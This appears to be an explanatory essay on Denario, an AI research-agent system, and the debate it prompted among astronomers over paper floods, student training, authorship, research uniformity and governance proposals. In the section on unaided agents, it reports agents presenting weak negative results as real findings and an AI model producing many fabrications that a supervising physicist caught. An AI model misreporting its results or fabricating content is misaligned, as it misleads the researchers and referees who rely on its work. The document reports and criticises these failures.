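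When the Denario paper came out, the cosmologist Peter Coles, who had not yet read it, predicted "strong reactions both in favour and against" in the blog post *Denario* (2025). Astronomers have since had many strong reactions of both kinds.

### A flood of papers

The best evidence on volume comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers looked for signs of AI-written text in the abstracts, then compared authors' output before and after their first detected use with that of similar authors who showed no such signs. AI use was associated with a 36% rise in output on arXiv, 53% on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, which covers mostly social science. The rise was largest, up to 89%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. This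 suggests that many of the extra papers came from people who had found writing in English a burden, and some of those papers presumably report good work.

The same study found that polished writing has become a worse guide to quality. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Referees can therefore no longer use polished writing as a rough way to judge a paper.

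These results are correlations, and researchers may adopt AI just when they have more to publish. The data also predate systems like Denario. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, points out that studies of this kind don't measure autonomous agents or whether results are correct. The closest test of the developers' claim about saved time is a simulation, reported in Nature's *Scientists using LLMs will ‘do more, less well’, modelling study predicts* (2026). It predicts that pressure to publish, combined with language models, will produce more papers, but less refined ones. This prediction depends on the simulation's assumptions, but they at least include the incentives that the developers' argument leaves out.

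David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University and at Denario's own Flatiron Institute, fears a policy called "let-them-cook", under which machines do nearly all the research and people read the results. In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, Hogg (2026) calls this the "literal, explicit proposal" of the Denario project. That is unfair to the developers, who say the opposite. But their stated aim does not restrict what users do, and a short script can run every module without a person.

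Hogg estimates that language models could eventually write papers at 100 million times the rate of one person, or more, by working about 100,000 times faster and running thousands of copies at once. Denario is only about 4,000 times faster, taking half an hour to write a paper that would take a person three months. At $4 each, 100 million papers would cost $400 million, but a thousand would cost only $4,000 and would be enough to cause serious trouble for a journal.

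Ethan Vishniac, editor-in-chief of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told Sokol (2026), in *The Last Astronomers*, that submissions from outside the established community keep rising. "The quantity of things of low quality can strangle the system," he said, and the only solution may be "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping". Such gatekeeping would hurt many of the people AI has helped to publish.

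arXiv has responded with sanctions for submissions that contain unchecked AI errors such as invented references, according to *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. This is a reasonable minimum, but it would do little about Denario's usual fault, which is to cite real papers that are relevant to a sentence but perhaps not the most relevant ones.

Even correct papers can do harm if there are too many of them. The physicist Gianfranco Bertone argues that a paper has "negative epistemic value" if it adds too little understanding to justify the attention it takes from editors, referees and readers. According to the University of Amsterdam's *AI can help scientists publish less* (2026), Bertone wants researchers to use AI to publish fewer, better papers. Denario could help with this if its users treated most of its papers as private notes.

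In *Large language models are not the problem*, the Cambridge cosmologist Peiris (2026) replies that astronomy had too many weak papers long before AI: "The paper mill is not an AI invention; it is a human one." Peiris accepts that AI may accelerate the problem but considers this "a risk of degree, not of kind". Peiris is right about the cause, but the degree matters a great deal when the number of competent referees stays roughly the same.

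### What students would lose

In September 2025 a guest speaker at New York University ran Denario live during a talk, while papers appeared on the screen behind him. According to Sokol, the speaker told an audience of mostly graduate students that such tools made graduate students unnecessary. Matthew Daunt, one of the students, called it "a very bizarre talk" and thought even Denario's most impressive outputs did not look very useful.

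The incident prompted Hogg to write an essay arguing that students are ends in themselves. A university takes them on so that they can learn, and they learn astrophysics only by doing it. If a machine does a project instead, the result comes faster but no student is trained as an astrophysicist. Hogg adds that almost nothing practical depends on astrophysical results, so there is little harm in waiting for them.

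Hogg concedes that "there might be room for debate" in sciences that can help people directly. Denario's team also tried the system on malaria and fertility treatment, where Hogg's argument is much weaker because a faster correct answer could matter to patients. Some astronomers reject the argument for their own field too. Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, told Sokol that hiding the truth so that people can feel they discovered it is "very narcissistic, in a way".

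In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, Trotta (2026) worries that students will become "little more than prompt engineers" and that universities will replace doctoral fellowships with cheaper AI credits. Trotta seems to have Denario in mind when describing an unnamed assistant that can write a hundred plausible-looking articles in an afternoon. The evidence that AI erodes skill is limited, because it comes from experiments on essay writing and creative thinking, and Trotta says only that it seems plausible that the results apply to science.

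Peiris answers that many supervisors already treat students as labour, handing them half-formed ideas and collecting the papers. That is a fair criticism of universities, but the difficulty remains. Denario's developers want a human expert to check every step, and experts mostly acquire their judgement by doing the coding and analysis that Denario takes over. For Denario to produce anything useful in the peptide project, for instance, someone had to know that the molecules clump together. Today's experts learned such things without AI, and it is unclear how future experts will learn them.

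### Who answers for the paper?

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues say that authorship both gives people credit and makes someone responsible for the results. They leave open how to share the credit, and call labelling AI-generated papers a "valuable but certainly insufficient" step. Hogg is more definite about responsibility, arguing that an author must be able to explain later why they did what they did, whereas a language model can only reconstruct its reasons from the output. Major publication ethics bodies also exclude AI tools from authorship.

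Peiris proposes that authors should be able to explain and defend every analysis in their papers, whatever tools they used. This is a good rule, but it conflicts with one of Denario's main attractions, its ability to suggest methods its users don't know. The team needed expertise in cosmology, machine learning and quantum physics to evaluate the tensor-train paper. A cosmologist working alone could have generated that paper but probably couldn't have defended it. Under Peiris's rule, the cosmologist would have to learn the method or find a collaborator, which would use up much of the time Denario had saved.

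Rules on disclosing AI use are also difficult to enforce. Sokol describes a 20-year-old in Chennai who built his own automated research pipeline. By his account, an American Astronomical Society journal accepted one of the pipeline's papers after peer review in March 2026, then rejected it because he had not disclosed the nature of his AI use.

### Would research grow more alike?

Denario had difficulty proposing new questions and noticing unexpected findings. Its developers fear that agents trained on the same literature will mostly produce work that agrees with it, and they draw on the work of several philosophers of science to examine this concern.

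Thomas Kuhn described long periods of "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles within an accepted framework, and occasional revolutions that replace the framework. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues think AI could bring about such a revolution or lead to "perpetual normal science". Paul Feyerabend held that progress often comes from breaking methodological rules. Language models might help by connecting distant ideas, but if everyone's models make the same connections, they would produce the uniformity he opposed.

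Imre Lakatos judged research programmes by whether they predict new facts or only fit known ones. Denario's developers ask whether it would still count as progress if a language model predicted well without any theory that people understand. They also draw on W. V. O. Quine, who held that beliefs form a web that is tested against evidence as a whole. They think language models change this web even though they "model language, not the world".

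This last description fits a language model alone better than it fits Denario, which runs code on data. For example, when the asteroid analysis failed to predict sizes, the failure came from the data, and the paper reported it. The worry about perpetual normal science is more convincing, since most of Denario's papers applied standard methods to a dataset someone had supplied.

Evidence from science at large is mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited more books, newer work and slightly less famous papers. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is less encouraging. Its published version, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026), reports that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, but that AI adoption shrank the range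 of topics by 4.6% and scientists' engagement with one another by 22%. Both findings could be true, because a researcher can cite a wider range of sources while working on the same popular problem as everyone else. Hao and colleagues' data also cover decades, so much of the AI in them predates language models.

### What agents can do without help

How much these objections matter depends partly on what agents can do unaided. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with much newer models than Denario's. They took the central question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

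The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

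Denario's developers hope to improve it by making its plans flexible and adding more agents that give feedback. The agents in this test could already change course, and AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers. More feedback may therefore not help Denario much unless its models can also recognise when to start again.

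Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. AI-written papers have done better in other tests. One paper by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, though two others from the same system did not. A leading language-research conference accepted a paper by the Zochi system, which had some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give such successes limited weight because developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. They also cite experiments in which a major conference reviewed the same submissions twice, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected the second time.

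Agents have done best where a program can score the result. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model. They can also do well under close supervision. Sokol reports that the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz said he guided Claude to a publishable paper in two weeks instead of an estimated year, but only because he caught its many fabrications.

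### From assistant to "epistemic actor"

In June 2026, five members of the Denario team and five other researchers took a more ambitious position in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*. They foresee "AI scientists", groups of agents that become "epistemic actors", taking part in scientific reasoning by proposing, testing and revising explanations.

The ten authors use Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible" to explain what remains for people to do. The term means everything that can be reached by extending or combining existing knowledge. Applying tensor trains to merger trees is an example, because both already existed. The authors think AI is superb at this kind of work, and that perhaps the overwhelming majority of papers consist of it. People, at their best, create new possibilities by reframing a problem or asking a question nobody had thought to ask.

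The distinction is useful, but if most research is within the adjacent possible, AI could take over most of what scientists do, and few of them will ever reframe a field. Those who do have usually spent years on ordinary problems first. The essay partly acknowledges this problem, warning that people who hand over the struggle of research may lose the abilities that original ideas require.

It also makes seven proposals:

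| Area | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Papers come with a machine-readable record of AI use and code that others can run |
| Peer review | Software checks code, data, statistics and citations, while referees concentrate on concepts |
| Dangerous uses | Developers test and restrict agents that have access to areas such as chemistry or biological design |
| Human approval | A person authorises any physical experiment or irreversible action |
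| Diversity | Funders support unusual methods and independent attempts to reproduce or refute results |
| Novelty | Funders and journals that use AI to assess work guard against rewarding the familiar |
| Credit | AI tools cannot be authors, and promotion depends on depth and reproducibility more than on volume |

The first proposal would help most with failures like the cyclic-peptide paper, since a referee could examine the code. It is also practical, because Denario already saves the code. Changing how universities promote people would matter more but is much harder. The 2025 paper acknowledges that quality is difficult to measure, which is one reason committees count papers.

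The team's position has changed in two ways since 2025. The earlier paper presented Denario as an assistant and suggested only as a philosophical possibility that language models might count as "epistemic agents", whereas the essay treats AI scientists as something to develop. The essay is also closer to the critics' views. In 2025 the team expected most researchers to use these tools responsibly, but the essay describes the present system as unfit for its purpose and warns that if it does not adapt, "it will break".

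The evidence has changed less. The essay's main demonstration is the symmetry in modified gravity, which Denario did not find without help. Its authors also seem unsure how close they are to AI scientists. Early on they write "We are not yet there", but they conclude that "The capability is there".
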